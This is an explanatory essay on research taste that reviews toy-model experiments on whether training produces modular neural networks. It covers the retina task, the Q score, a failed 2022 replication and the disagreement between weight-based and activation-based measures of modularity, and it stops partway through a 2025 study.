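# Research-taste lessons from toy-model modularity experiments in alignment

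## The conjecture that training makes networks modular, and the small projects that tested it

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact more within themselves than with each other. An animal's body is quite modular. The heart and the liver do different jobs, and the cells of each exchange signals mostly with their neighbours. An artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) are set by training, may have very little modularity. Suppose a network receives two unrelated photographs and has to label both. It would be modular if one group of units handled the first photograph, another group handled the second, and few connections ran between the groups. The task doesn't require any connections between the groups, but training tends to produce them anyway, and they are hard to remove afterwards. Researchers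 call this effect neural interference.

From 2021 to 2024, several small groups asked when training produces modular networks. They worked in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Many worked part-time, often with networks small enough to draw on a page. Their results were ambiguous, which makes the projects useful for studying research taste, the judgement about which questions, measures and tests deserve time.

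The researchers had two reasons to care whether networks become modular. The first was interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, which would be easier if they could study one part at a time. The second was that modularity might help them control an AI system's goals. People seem to keep what they want somewhat apart from what they know. If an AI system did the same, its builders might find the part that holds the goal, check it, and freeze it while the rest of the system went on learning. The team that sketched this plan in 2022 highly doubted it would work as it stood, but offered it to show why the foundations mattered.

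### What a selection theorem would have to state

The question came from biology, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took it up in his 2019 post *Evolution of Modularity*, which draws on a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook. Living things are modular at many scales. Protein subunits keep their function when a biologist fuses them to another protein, and a bacterium with a swapped receptor circuit will follow a different chemical. But genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by copying, mutating and selecting candidate designs, typically produce tangled designs. Evolution and genetic algorithms both select blindly, so something in the conditions or the machinery must differ.

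Two years later Wentworth had made this puzzle part of a wider search for selection theorems. A selection theorem shows that a given selection or training process, under certain conditions, produces systems with a particular structure. The usual example is the coherence theorems of decision theory. They prove, under certain assumptions, that an agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility if no other strategy does better than its own in every situation. A process that removes beaten strategies should therefore leave agents that behave this way. These theorems describe only behaviour, and in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), Wentworth asked for results about internal structure, such as whether evolved systems have separate modules for their model of the world, their goals and their search for plans. Simulations had produced modules, but Wentworth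 knew of no general theorem that explained them. The post suggested two ideas that might lead to one. A changing environment might favour modules, or modules might go with "broad" optima, which are solutions that still perform well after small changes to their parameters.

Any such theorem has to specify the process, the conditions and the structure, and researchers already disagreed about how to define the structure. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) describes several definitions of a module. A systems biologist may mean a group of nodes with more links inside it than out of it, while a geneticist may mean a set of genes that switch on together. Work on neural networks has the same split. Structural modularity is defined by a network's weights or connections, and functional modularity by what parts of the network compute or affect, whatever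 the wiring. The two can differ because a strong connection can carry a signal that doesn't affect the output.

### Two causes proposed in biology

Biologists have not settled why modularity evolves either. Lorenz and colleagues reviewed theories based on gene duplication, robustness to damage and the exchange of DNA between organisms, among others. The alignment projects concentrated on two possible causes that a researcher can switch on and off in a simulation.

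One is modularly varying goals, a training regime in which the goal changes repeatedly but its subtasks stay the same. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed it in 2005 after evolving logic circuits and small neural networks; for the circuits, they changed the goal every 20 generations. In a tangled network, a mutation that repairs one behaviour is likely to disturb others, so adapting to a new goal may require many parameters to shift together. In a modular network, only the part that handles the altered piece of the goal has to change. If that part holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. Modular lineages therefore recover first after each change and leave more descendants. Under a fixed goal this advantage disappears, and in the 2005 simulations even populations that started out modular soon stopped being modular. Changing randomly between goals with no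 subtasks in common did not produce modules.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the idea to a case they could solve with algebra. Each individual is a matrix *A* that turns a set of inputs *V* into outputs, and its fitness is

F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

Here F₀ is a constant and *U* holds the correct outputs, so the last term penalises mistakes. The middle term penalises large entries in the matrix, and ε sets how heavily. An individual counts as modular when *A* is close to block-diagonal, meaning each group of inputs affects only its own group of outputs. Constant goals gave non-modular matrices and slow convergence. Goals that varied but kept the same subproblems gave modular matrices quickly, and the modularity declined once the variation stopped. The penalty on large entries applied in both cases,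 so it cannot alone explain the difference, which comes from the variation in goals.

Some examples from real organisms suggest the theory is right. An animal that moves to a new habitat may need a different diet but the same way of breathing, and digestion and respiration are separate systems. Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, have had almost the same job throughout evolution, and most of their pieces have no obvious function of their own. These examples were picked after the fact, though, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, pointed out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change often enough to matter.

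Their own candidate was connection cost, a penalty on the number, strength or length of a network's connections. In a nervous system, fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay the signal. Suppose a task has two independent halves. A connection that helps with one half can improve the answers enough to outweigh its penalty, whereas a connection between the halves carries the same penalty and improves nothing. Selection therefore removes the connections between the halves and leaves separate clusters. On this account modules are a by-product, and they appear even if the environment never changes, because removing a useless connection helps immediately. Clune and colleagues thought this an advantage over the rival theory, because an ability to adapt quickly helps only in the long run and selection for it may be weak.

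The cost theory also has trouble explaining modularity in biology. If cost were the general cause, connections should take substantial resources wherever modules occur. That is plausible for the brain but much less so for a bacterium, whose signalling molecules take few resources to make. A version that penalises distance fits better, since cells of all kinds signal mostly to their neighbours.

The cause of modularity matters a lot to someone who wants a theorem about trained networks. If the cause is varying goals, modularity depends on the history of the training task, whereas if it is a connection cost, modularity depends on a penalty that a programmer can add in a line of code.

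### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon tested small neural networks on a problem that later became the standard test for both causes. The network receives a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high, each on or off. The left four pixels form one square and the right four another. Certain patterns in each square count as an object, though the list of patterns differs slightly between the two squares. There are two goals. Under "left AND right", the network must output yes only if both squares contain an object; under "left OR right", one object is enough. An image with an object only on the left should therefore get a no under the first goal and a yes under the second.

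A person wiring up a solution would draw two small circuits, one that uses only the left square to detect whether it holds an object and one that does the same for the right. A final unit would combine their outputs. Moving from AND to OR would require changing only that final unit. The pair of goals is a minimal case of modularly varying goals, in which the subtasks stay the same and only their combination changes.

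This is a toy task, a small artificial problem chosen because it is quick to run and its intended solution is known. Eight binary pixels allow only 256 images, so a program can test a network on every possible input in about a millisecond. Clune and colleagues used networks with at most eight, four and two units in the three hidden layers between the pixels and the answer. Even so, about 10⁹⁰ networks are possible by their count, and many of them answer every image correctly without being modular. This makes the task a usable test, because if modules appear reliably, something other than the need for right answers has produced them.

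### The Q score

Drawings of networks persuade people too easily, and the experiments needed a number. Most used the Q score, a measure from network science that compares connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For a network whose nodes someone has sorted into groups,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_vw − k_v k_w / 2m] δ(c_v, c_w)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of nodes *v* and *w*, including each node paired with itself. *A_vw* is 1 if the two nodes are connected and 0 otherwise. The network has *m* connections in total, and *k_v* is the number that meet at node *v*. The fraction *k_v k_w* / 2*m* is the expected number of connections between *v* and *w* if connections were placed at random without changing how many each node has. The last factor, δ, is 1 when *v* and *w* belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group contribute to the sum.

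In a network of four nodes, one connection joins *a* to *b* and another joins *c* to *d*. Then *m* is 2, every node has one connection, and the expected number for any pair is 1 × 1 / 4. If each joined pair is a group, the group of *a* and *b* contributes four ordered pairs. Their *A* values add up to 2 and their expected values to 1, which leaves an excess of 1. The other group gives the same, so the total is 2, and dividing by 2*m* = 4 gives Q = 1/2. If all four nodes are in one group instead, the *A* values of the sixteen ordered pairs add up to 4 and so do the expected values, so Q = 0, as it is for any network placed in a single group, however dense its connections.

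To score a whole network, a program searches for the grouping with the highest Q. This search will find some apparent groups even in noise, so researchers need a null model, a comparison network or shuffled data that shows what score chance alone would give. Kashtan and Alon rescaled their scores against the average for networks with randomly placed connections. Researchers also have to turn a neural network into a plain graph before applying the formula, and how they do that is one reason rival measures later disagreed.

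Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the fixed "left AND right" goal for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each condition. Selection for correct answers alone gave a median Q of 0.18; adding a connection cost raised it to 0.42. The best grouping put the left and right pixels in different groups in 56 per cent of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. This split is more informative than Q, because the connection cost also raised Q, though not as far, on a task with no natural halves, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. A high Q on its own is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the parts of its task.

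### The camp projects

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme that puts newcomers into teams for a few months, each with a concrete research proposal. In 2021 a team of five tried to train networks directly for modularity. They grouped neurons by how similarly they behaved, using three measures of similarity, and planned to reward the network for forming such groups. They ran out of time before they got the parts of this method working together. They observed that a modular network is not automatically easier to interpret, which weakens the first of the two hopes.

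The main project began at the 2022 camp. Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall, who were new to alignment research and had Wentworth as their mentor, set out to learn which pressures select for modularity. They hoped to produce one or a few selection theorems. Their first two posts, published on 4 April 2022, came from about ten weeks of part-time work. The first reviewed the biological theories, and the second gave a plan and early results, including a mostly failed attempt to reproduce the 2005 retina experiment. CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, lists five posts, the last from August, and reports that the work continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

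The team was small for a question about learned systems in general, and it lacked people more than ideas. By June 2022 one person was coding experiments. The team had more theories than results, and on 16 June they published ten proposals and invited readers to run them. Some would have repeated old work, such as the logic-circuit half of the 2005 study. Others were new: penalizing the distance between units, adding noise to the inputs, making one subtask depend on the answer to another, or checking whether larger networks are more modular.

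With ten candidates and one programmer, choosing what to run first mattered about as much as running it well. The list gave little help with that choice. A few entries included a prediction, such as that adding parameters should raise the modularity score if size were the cause. Most ended in open questions, with no result specified in advance that would have led the team to drop the idea.

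## The failed replication of the retina experiment

The 2022 team started with modularly varying goals because it was the leading theory in biology and a simulation already supported it. They planned to reproduce that simulation and then apply the idea to larger networks trained by modern methods. They failed to reproduce it. Networks that evolved under alternating goals were no more modular than those that evolved under a fixed one, and the team put the larger experiments on hold while they tried to find out why.

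### The two results they built on

In Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiment, populations evolved non-modular networks under the fixed goal "left AND right". When the goal alternated between "left AND right" and "left OR right" every few generations, the networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Lorenz and colleagues note in their review that these populations also evolved faster than those with a fixed goal. Random changes of goal gave a smaller speed-up.

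The 2013 experiment by Clune and colleagues kept the task and mutated its networks in nearly the same way. Each population held 1,000 networks. In each generation, a new network had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and the same chance of losing one, and its weights could move up or down a scale of four values. Selection always counted correct answers but counted the connection cost only a quarter of the time. Even this mild pressure improved both the answers and the modularity. The median run with a connection cost classified all 256 images correctly, while the median run without one classified about 98 per cent correctly, missing about five images.

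They then tested whether the modular networks adapted faster. They collected 50 perfect networks from each condition, which took 110 runs with a cost and 320 without. For each network, they filled a new population with 1,000 copies, switched the goal once, from AND to OR, and counted the generations until some network was perfect again. The median was 3 generations for networks from the cost condition and 65 for the others. For the opposite switch, from OR to AND, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Modularity may not account for the whole gap. The networks from the cost condition also had fewer units and connections, so evolution had less to retune, and the cost still applied after the switch.

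Clune and colleagues also tested the 2005 idea of varying goals in their own program, without a connection cost. At the most favourable rate of change, modularity rose to about the level that a connection cost produced under a fixed goal. The effect was weaker when the goal changed too slowly. This is the closest thing to an independent replication of the 2005 result, and it used a different algorithm for choosing parents. The 2022 team cited Clune's paper for its connection costs and its single switch of goal, but did not mention this result when discussing why their own attempt had failed.

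### The attempt in 2022

The team tried only the 2005 study's neural networks, which were simpler to program than its logic circuits. They used an evolutionary algorithm, as Kashtan and Alon had, on networks with fewer than twenty nodes, but changed some details. For example, they simplified the rule for choosing which networks reproduce, because they saw no reason why the exact rule should affect modularity. When no modules appeared, they tried other selection rules, mutation rates and population sizes, but the networks were never modular. The text of their write-up doesn't give Q scores or the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether alternating the goals had no effect or a small one.

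The team argued that if varying goals were as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggested, small changes to the set-up shouldn't remove the effect. This is a fair argument against the broad theory but a weaker one against the 2005 experiment itself. It also assumes that the changes were small in the respect that matters to the effect, which nobody had checked.

In April they said they were working on a more exact copy. In June they wrote that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it with anyone who asked. CallumMcDougall's list of the project's posts includes no report of a finished replication.

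### Four explanations and the tests that separate them

A null result is one in which the expected effect doesn't appear. This one had at least four possible explanations.

The effect may not be general, since Kashtan and Alon may have got modules through luck or some peculiarity of one program. Something similar happened with a 1992 study, which found that a bias towards short connections made simulated networks more modular. A later study, which Clune and colleagues cite, didn't find the same with other learning algorithms. But luck seems unlikely here, because in 2013 a second group also got modules from varying goals on the same task.

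The changed procedure may have affected the result. Alternating goals favour modular networks only if networks that adapt quickly leave more descendants in the few generations before the next switch. A selection rule that keeps too many slow adapters, or lets one network take over the population too soon, could remove that advantage. A badly chosen interval between switches could also remove it, since the interval mattered so much in 2013. The team's published list of settings doesn't include the interval.

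Another possibility is that selection would have favored modular networks, but the search never found one. Good networks of any kind are rare in this task. Clune and colleagues generated more than two billion at random, and the best classified only 62 of the 256 images correctly. They also used a special search to map the perfect networks, and found them at both high and low modularity. Runs that selected only for correct answers never ended among the highly modular networks with little wiring. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), found the same problem in larger networks. A high-performing modular design existed, but simulations that changed the connections gradually always settled on non-modular ones.

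The team favoured a fourth explanation, which they called fine-tuning. If the same two goals alternate for thousands of generations, evolution can find a non-modular network that needs only a few changes to switch from solving one goal to solving the other. Such a network may handle that switch better than a modular one but still fail to adapt to other goals.

Each of these explanations predicts tangled networks in the team's program under both fixed and alternating goals, which is exactly what the team saw. Running the program with yet another mutation rate would not have told them apart. Three other experiments could have:

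| Explanation | Run the 2005 code unchanged, many times | Plant a modular network in the team's program | Use randomly sampled goals in the team's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is not general | No modules, or modules that vanish after almost any change to the code | It loses its modules | No modules |
| The changed procedure mattered | Modules, until the team's procedure replaces the original | It loses its modules | No modules |
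| The search could not reach modules | Modules, if the original search can reach them | It spreads and stays modular | No modules |
| Networks became fine-tuned | No modules, at least in long runs | Tangled networks overtake it | Modules |

Running the original code can show whether the replication failed because the effect is fragile or because the team changed the procedure. A researcher would first confirm that the code still produces modules, then introduce the team's changes one at a time. The procedure was at fault if one identifiable change removes the modules, but if nearly any change does, the effect isn't general.

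The planted network is a positive control, a case known to contain the effect, used to check that the method can detect it. A researcher would wire a modular solution by hand, put copies into the starting population and alternate the goals. If the copies take over and stay modular, the search was the problem, and the other three explanations become less likely. For comparison, the researcher would repeat the run under a fixed goal, where the copies should lose their modules. An easier control is to add a connection cost to the same program. The team planned to repeat the 2013 experiment, "just in case", and modules in that run would have shown that their search could find modular networks and that their score could detect them. But a connection cost also pushes the search towards modular networks, so success with it wouldn't show whether the search could find them without it.

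Randomly sampling goals from a very large set distinguishes fine-tuning from the other three. The network rarely sees the same goal twice, so it can't tune itself to a particular switch between goals.

### How far a null result should move a belief

A calculation shows what the looseness of the replication cost. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher starts with a belief of 0.6 that alternating goals make networks modular. If the theory is false, a null result is very likely, say 0.95. If the theory is true, a loose replication might still miss the effect half the time, because of a changed selection rule or a weak search. The belief after a null result is then

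(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.68 ≈ 0.44

Months of work have moved the researcher from leaning towards the theory to leaning slightly against it. Now suppose that the replication follows the original closely and includes a positive control that works. A true theory would then rarely give a null, say with a chance of 0.1:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14

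A researcher at 0.14 could reasonably drop the theory and move on, which is hard to justify at 0.44.

The many settings that the team tried add less evidence than they seem to, because all the runs came from one program. Five independent null results, each with the loose replication's numbers, would lower the belief from 0.6 to about 0.06. But if the program's selection step contained a mistake, or its search could not reach modular networks, every run would fail for the same reason, and the fifth null result would add almost nothing to the first.

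If the loose replication had found modules, the belief would have risen to 0.94 with the same invented numbers, close to the 0.96 from a faithful copy. The result would also have shown that the effect survives changes of detail. So a quick, loose version was a sensible first experiment. After it failed, the most useful next step was probably to run Kashtan's code.

### Whether fine-tuning rescued the theory or improved it

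The fine-tuning idea came after the null result, so it deserves some suspicion, because researchers can protect almost any theory from a bad result by adding an explanation afterwards. But it did correct a real mistake in the argument. The original argument compared modular networks with typical tangled ones, but selection keeps the best networks it finds, and some tangled network may need even fewer changes than a modular one. The team wrote that they wished they had considered this earlier.

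The correction also predicted that randomly sampled goals would produce modules without any connection cost. The original theory gave no reason to expect random sampling to succeed where alternation had failed. The team cautioned that the optimiser might fail to converge when the goal kept changing. But convergence is easy to check, and if the networks learn to solve each new goal without becoming modular, the fine-tuning explanation has failed.

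The retina task is poorly suited to this test because it has only two yes-or-no answers to combine. There are sixteen ways to combine them, ten of which depend on both, so the combinations would soon repeat during evolution. A task with numerical answers would be better, as in the team's later proposal with pairs of digits. The retina task could still provide a smaller test. A researcher could take the tangled networks that evolved under AND and OR and switch them to a combination they had not evolved under, such as "exactly one side contains an object". If the networks had been fine-tuned for the familiar switch, they should recover quickly from it and slowly from the new one. A hand-built modular network should show much less difference.

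The fine-tuning explanation accounts for the team's failure to find modules, but it makes the earlier successes harder to explain. Kashtan and Alon repeatedly alternated the same two goals and reported modules, and Clune and colleagues also got modules from varying goals. If the explanation is right, something must have prevented fine-tuning in those populations. Perhaps their runs stopped before a tuned network took over, but that would need its own test. Fine-tuning improved the theory as a guide to what to try next, but it explains the published results less well than the simple suggestion that something in the team's program was different.

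One commenter on the team's post doubted that alternating the goals should have worked at all. If a soil microbe lives for a week, some generations are born in winter and others in summer. Its genome could carry a season sensor that triggers the right behaviour, so the microbe would not need to evolve again when the season changed. The retina networks could not do this because their only inputs were the eight pixels, which did not indicate the current goal. A team member replied that earlier work on gene networks came close to the commenter's case. In that work, one network has to produce two largely overlapping patterns of activity, and its starting state determines which one it produces. It is unclear whether the mechanism is the same, but this setup would be a fairer model of any environment whose changes repeat.

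### What counts as a modular change of goal

The theory concerns goals that change "modularly", but the team found that the papers behind it didn't define the word, so they wrote a definition. Each goal has its own loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The change from one goal to another is modular if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two networks have identical parameters except inside a single module. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean the lowest possible loss and considered only networks with many more parameters than the task requires.

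The definition gives the intended answer for the retina, since the networks for AND and OR can be identical except for the final unit. But it requires only that such a pair exists, and the team recognised that they still had to show why selection would find it.

A commenter pointed out that the definition is far too broad. A network can often do its task with, say, 10 per cent of its parameters. If two goals have nothing in common, one network could solve the first goal with that 10 per cent and leave the rest idle. A second network could solve the other goal by replacing the working 10 per cent and keeping the idle part unchanged. The two networks would differ only inside one module, so the change would count as modular even though the goals share no subtask.

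This is a serious problem for the theory, because the 2005 study reported that switching between unrelated goals did not produce modules. A definition that counts unrelated goals as a modular change removes the difference the experiment was supposed to demonstrate. The team's restriction to networks with many spare parameters makes the problem worse, because those networks have the most idle parts.

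The commenter considered two repairs. The first was to count a change as more modular the fewer parameters it requires, but that would mostly measure how easy the easier of the two goals is. The second was to discard irrelevant parameters before applying the definition. A team member thought this more promising, but the commenter expected "irrelevant" to be hard to define. Redundancy is one source of difficulty. If a network contains two copies of the same detector and either is enough, deleting one copy changes no answers, so both would count as irrelevant in a test that deletes one part at a time. The team hoped to solve the problem by measuring how much information a module shares with the output, but they didn't yet have a way to do this.

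### Which details decide whether modules appear

Simulated gene networks have provided more evidence than the retina about how sensitive these effects are. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner evolved networks towards one target pattern of gene activity, then added targets that shared some of its parts, and the networks became more modular. Qin and colleagues (2018) found this demonstration persuasive but noted that the modular structures did not come to dominate as they do in nature. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes a related model in which the targets alternated, and modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. The researchers first suspected that too much of the target was changing at once, but a version in which only half the genes took part also failed. They then listed the remaining differences from Espinosa-Soto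 and Wagner's model, which were whether the targets were presented in turn or together, whether gene activity was continuous or discrete, and what kind of disturbances were used. Their next step was to build hybrids that combined features of both models, and the retina replication needed the same approach.

At least one of those differences affects the outcome in a model of this kind. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* (2018) selected for one pattern of gene activity during the first 2,000 generations and for two patterns during the next 8,000. When the simulation disturbed the networks' starting states more often, modularity rose more after the second pattern was added. This is probably because some connections between modules do harm only from certain starting states, so a network that starts from more states exposes more of those connections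 to selection.

Listing the relevant details is only a start. Bushnaq, of the 2022 team, has illustrated the general point with a sled. A researcher may learn which dozen variables to hold fixed so that the sled always moves at the same speed, but still be unable to predict its speed at other settings without knowing the laws of motion and friction.

Mutation is one detail for which researchers have worked out a mechanism. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, evolved pairs of matrices *A* and *B* whose product had to equal a target matrix. The target never changed, and connections carried no fitness penalty. In the simplest modular case, the target is the identity matrix, which passes each input to its own output. Both modular and non-modular pairs can produce it, but the non-modular pairs vastly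 outnumber the modular ones. For instance, *A* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and *B* with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) both mix their inputs, and the mixing cancels out in the product.

Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. The populations solved the task with tangled matrices under that rule, but they became modular when a mutation multiplied the weight by a random number instead. A typical additive mutation in these simulations was about 0.05, enough to make a connection that had shrunk to 0.01 several times stronger. A typical multiplication changed a weight by about a quarter, which would leave the same connection near 0.01. Weak connections therefore tend to stay weak under multiplication, and the population collects around solutions with as few strong connections as the task allows. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is also the better model of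 real mutations, because changes to a molecule's bonds tend to multiply its reaction rates. Making deletion more common doesn't have the same effect. Clune and colleagues made losing a connection ten times as likely as gaining one in their retina program, and the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

The 2022 team simplified the selection rule, guessing that the exact rule shouldn't matter. Friedlander and colleagues' simulations support this guess, since they tried three standard ways of choosing parents and found similar results with each. But they also found that the population can't escape from non-modular solutions if selection is too strict, so a simpler rule could still make the experiment fail by selecting too harshly.

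The conditions of a selection theorem have to include how the process changes its candidates, as well as which ones it keeps, because the same modular goal produced modules under one mutation rule but not the other. Kashtan and his co-authors used additive mutations in their models of varying goals wherever there was a choice, and Friedlander and colleagues expected that multiplicative ones would make modules appear over a wider range of settings. Anyone who asks Kashtan for the 2005 code could test that too.

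## Measures of modularity that disagreed about the same networks

A report that no modules appeared is only as reliable as the method used to look for them. By June 2022 the team knew of cases in which two methods had given opposite results. In one case, Daniel Filan and colleagues at UC Berkeley had seemed to find modules in ordinary trained networks.

### Cutting a graph of weights

Filan later explained the motive in a doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, writing that an engineer who wants to read a network as a multi-step program seems to need it to have modular parts.

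The group's method starts by turning the network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node, and the absolute size of the weight between two neurons becomes the strength of their link. The graph ignores the sign and direction of a connection. It also leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then divides the nodes into a fixed number of groups and looks for a division with a low normalised cut:

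N = Σ cut(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

The sum runs over the groups. For a group Xᵢ, cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links that leave it. vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the links at each of its nodes, added up over the nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice. N is close to 0 when almost all the link strength lies inside groups. The division by volume matters because the algorithm could otherwise get a low score by splitting off one weakly connected neuron. All of that neuron's links leave its group, so after the division it contributes 1 to the sum, the highest possible value for a group.

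A network's cut may be low only because the network is sparsely connected, so the group compared each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. Shuffling moves the weights of each layer to random positions within that layer, so each copy has the same weights as the original, including the zeros, in a different arrangement. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of the work, tested pruned networks, which had many of their weakest weights removed during training. It compared each network with 320 shuffled copies and counted it as significantly clusterable only if its cut was lower than the cuts of all 320.

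The results depended on the training images. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, was more clusterable than all its shuffles. So were about two-thirds of those trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Five of the other CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their shuffles. If training had no effect on the arrangement of the weights, this would happen to a network about once in 321 tries, so chance can't explain five out of ten. By this measure, training on CIFAR-10 often made networks less modular than a random arrangement of the same weights.

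In 2021 the group concluded that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more so than the same networks with their weights shuffled. They had been careful not to overstate the effect, and in 2020 they found the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Some of their own controls cast doubt on whether a low cut indicates parts with separate functions. They trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels, a task with no subtasks for modules to match. The networks that memorised the labels were as clusterable as networks trained on real digits. In another test, each input contained two different images side by side, which gives the task two natural halves. These networks' cuts were further below those of their shuffled versions than control networks' cuts were, but they were no lower in absolute terms. In a very deep network,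 the algorithm can also get a low cut by grouping neighbouring layers, simply because each layer connects to the next.

The group then tested clusters by removing neurons. One test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares the effect of removing a cluster's neurons within a layer with that of removing a random group. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) described image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", including some as large as those trained on ImageNet. Removing neurons gives better evidence about function, but the test starts from clusters already identified in the graph, so it could miss a function that is spread across several of them.

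### Two warnings from 2022

In a footnote about this work in its June 2022 list of experiments, the team reported that, according to Filan, the group had rerun the experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more of it than chance would produce. The footnote doesn't name the measure or the networks, so it is unclear how much of the published result the rerun undermines. The reported finding is hard to reconcile with what Casper and colleagues, from the same group, wrote that year.

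The team also warned in the list that weight-based and derivative-based measures seemed to give very different answers. On the same network, one might show statistically significant modularity and the other none. The team gave no figures.

Measures based on weights and measures based on derivatives can disagree in the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero unless their total input is positive. Suppose a unit has a large incoming weight but a bias so negative that its total input never rises above zero. The weight puts a strong link in the graph, but the derivative is zero because a small change in the sending unit doesn't change the receiving unit's output.

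### Units with the same causes and units with the same effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, made the most systematic comparison of measures. They treated a module as a group of units that function similarly. Upstream measures judge this similarity by how units respond to inputs, and downstream measures judge it by how units affect later parts of the network.

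The simplest upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two units' activity over *K* inputs:

S_ij = | Σ_k (h_i(x_k) − h̄_i)(h_j(x_k) − h̄_j) | / (K − 1)

Here h_i(x_k) is the activity of unit *i* on input *k*, and h̄_i is its average. Two units score highly if they rise and fall together, or if one reliably rises as the other falls. A typical downstream measure uses the network's outputs *y* instead:

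S_ij = | average over inputs of Σ_o (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j) |

Two units score highly on this measure if small changes in them affect the same outputs. Lange and colleagues added a second upstream measure, which compares the units' sensitivity to each input pixel, and a second downstream measure, which uses the second derivatives of the loss. They used each of the four measures with and without rescaling, for a total of eight. For each of the eight, they built a graph that linked units by similarity instead of by the network's connections, then searched for the grouping with the highest Q score.

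They applied all eight to more than 300 networks trained on MNIST. The basic network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and others were wider or deeper. Before running the experiments they wrote down four predictions, which was rare in this field, and all four turned out wrong to some degree. They expected dropout, which switches off random units during training, to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. Instead it raised the score more than any other method they tried, though much less in wider networks.

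Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made the units within each cluster near-copies of one another, probably because a copy could replace a unit that was switched off during training. A group of near-copies gets a high modularity score, but it isn't a part with its own function, as an engineer would want a module to be. A researcher who looked only at the score would have reported that dropout causes modularity.

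The fourth prediction was that all the measures would roughly agree. Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The same split appeared in the wider and deeper networks. A graph can have several groupings with almost equally high scores, so two measures might have picked different ones by chance. To check this, Lange and colleagues scored the groups found by one measure on the similarities from another, and saw the same pattern.

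This disagreement can arise in a network with only two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Hidden units *a* and *b* copy the first input, while *c* and *d* copy the second. The first output adds *a* and *c*, and the second adds *b* and *d*. Every connection has a weight of 1, and the two inputs vary independently.

Covariance links *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, because those pairs always have the same activity. Output sensitivity links *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, because those pairs affect the same output. The weights form a ring of eight nodes, and the algorithm can cut it into two equal arcs in several ways that score equally well.

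| Measure | Best grouping of the hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (upstream) | *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* | Q = 1/2 |
| Output sensitivity (downstream) | *a*, *c* and *b*, *d* | Q = 1/2 |
| Normalised cut, two groups | The two groupings tie | N = 1/2 |

Both Q scores are the highest possible for two groups, but the upstream and downstream measures group the network differently. Scoring the upstream groups on the downstream similarities lowers Q to −1/2, because every downstream link runs between those groups. A researcher who compared only the two original scores would wrongly conclude that the measures agreed perfectly. Whether *a* and *b* belong to the same module depends on whether modules are defined by shared causes or shared effects.

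Real networks are less extreme, and training slightly increased the agreement between the two families. MNIST may also be a poor place to look for modules, since recognising a single digit has no obvious subtasks. Lange and colleagues thought the families might agree more in larger networks trained on more structured tasks.

### How separate the wiring has to be

Wiring is easy to measure, and researchers could infer function from it if structural modularity guaranteed functional modularity. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether it does, using networks whose wiring they controlled. Each network had two modules, each densely connected internally, with a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. In the main test, each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits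 if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not.

The task divides neatly. Each module can recognise its own digit and needs to tell the other only whether it is odd or even, which takes one bit. The Q score is also easy to work out. A fraction 1/(1 + *p*) of all connections lies inside the modules, and chance would put half of them there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

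It runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, to 1/2, when nothing connects the modules.

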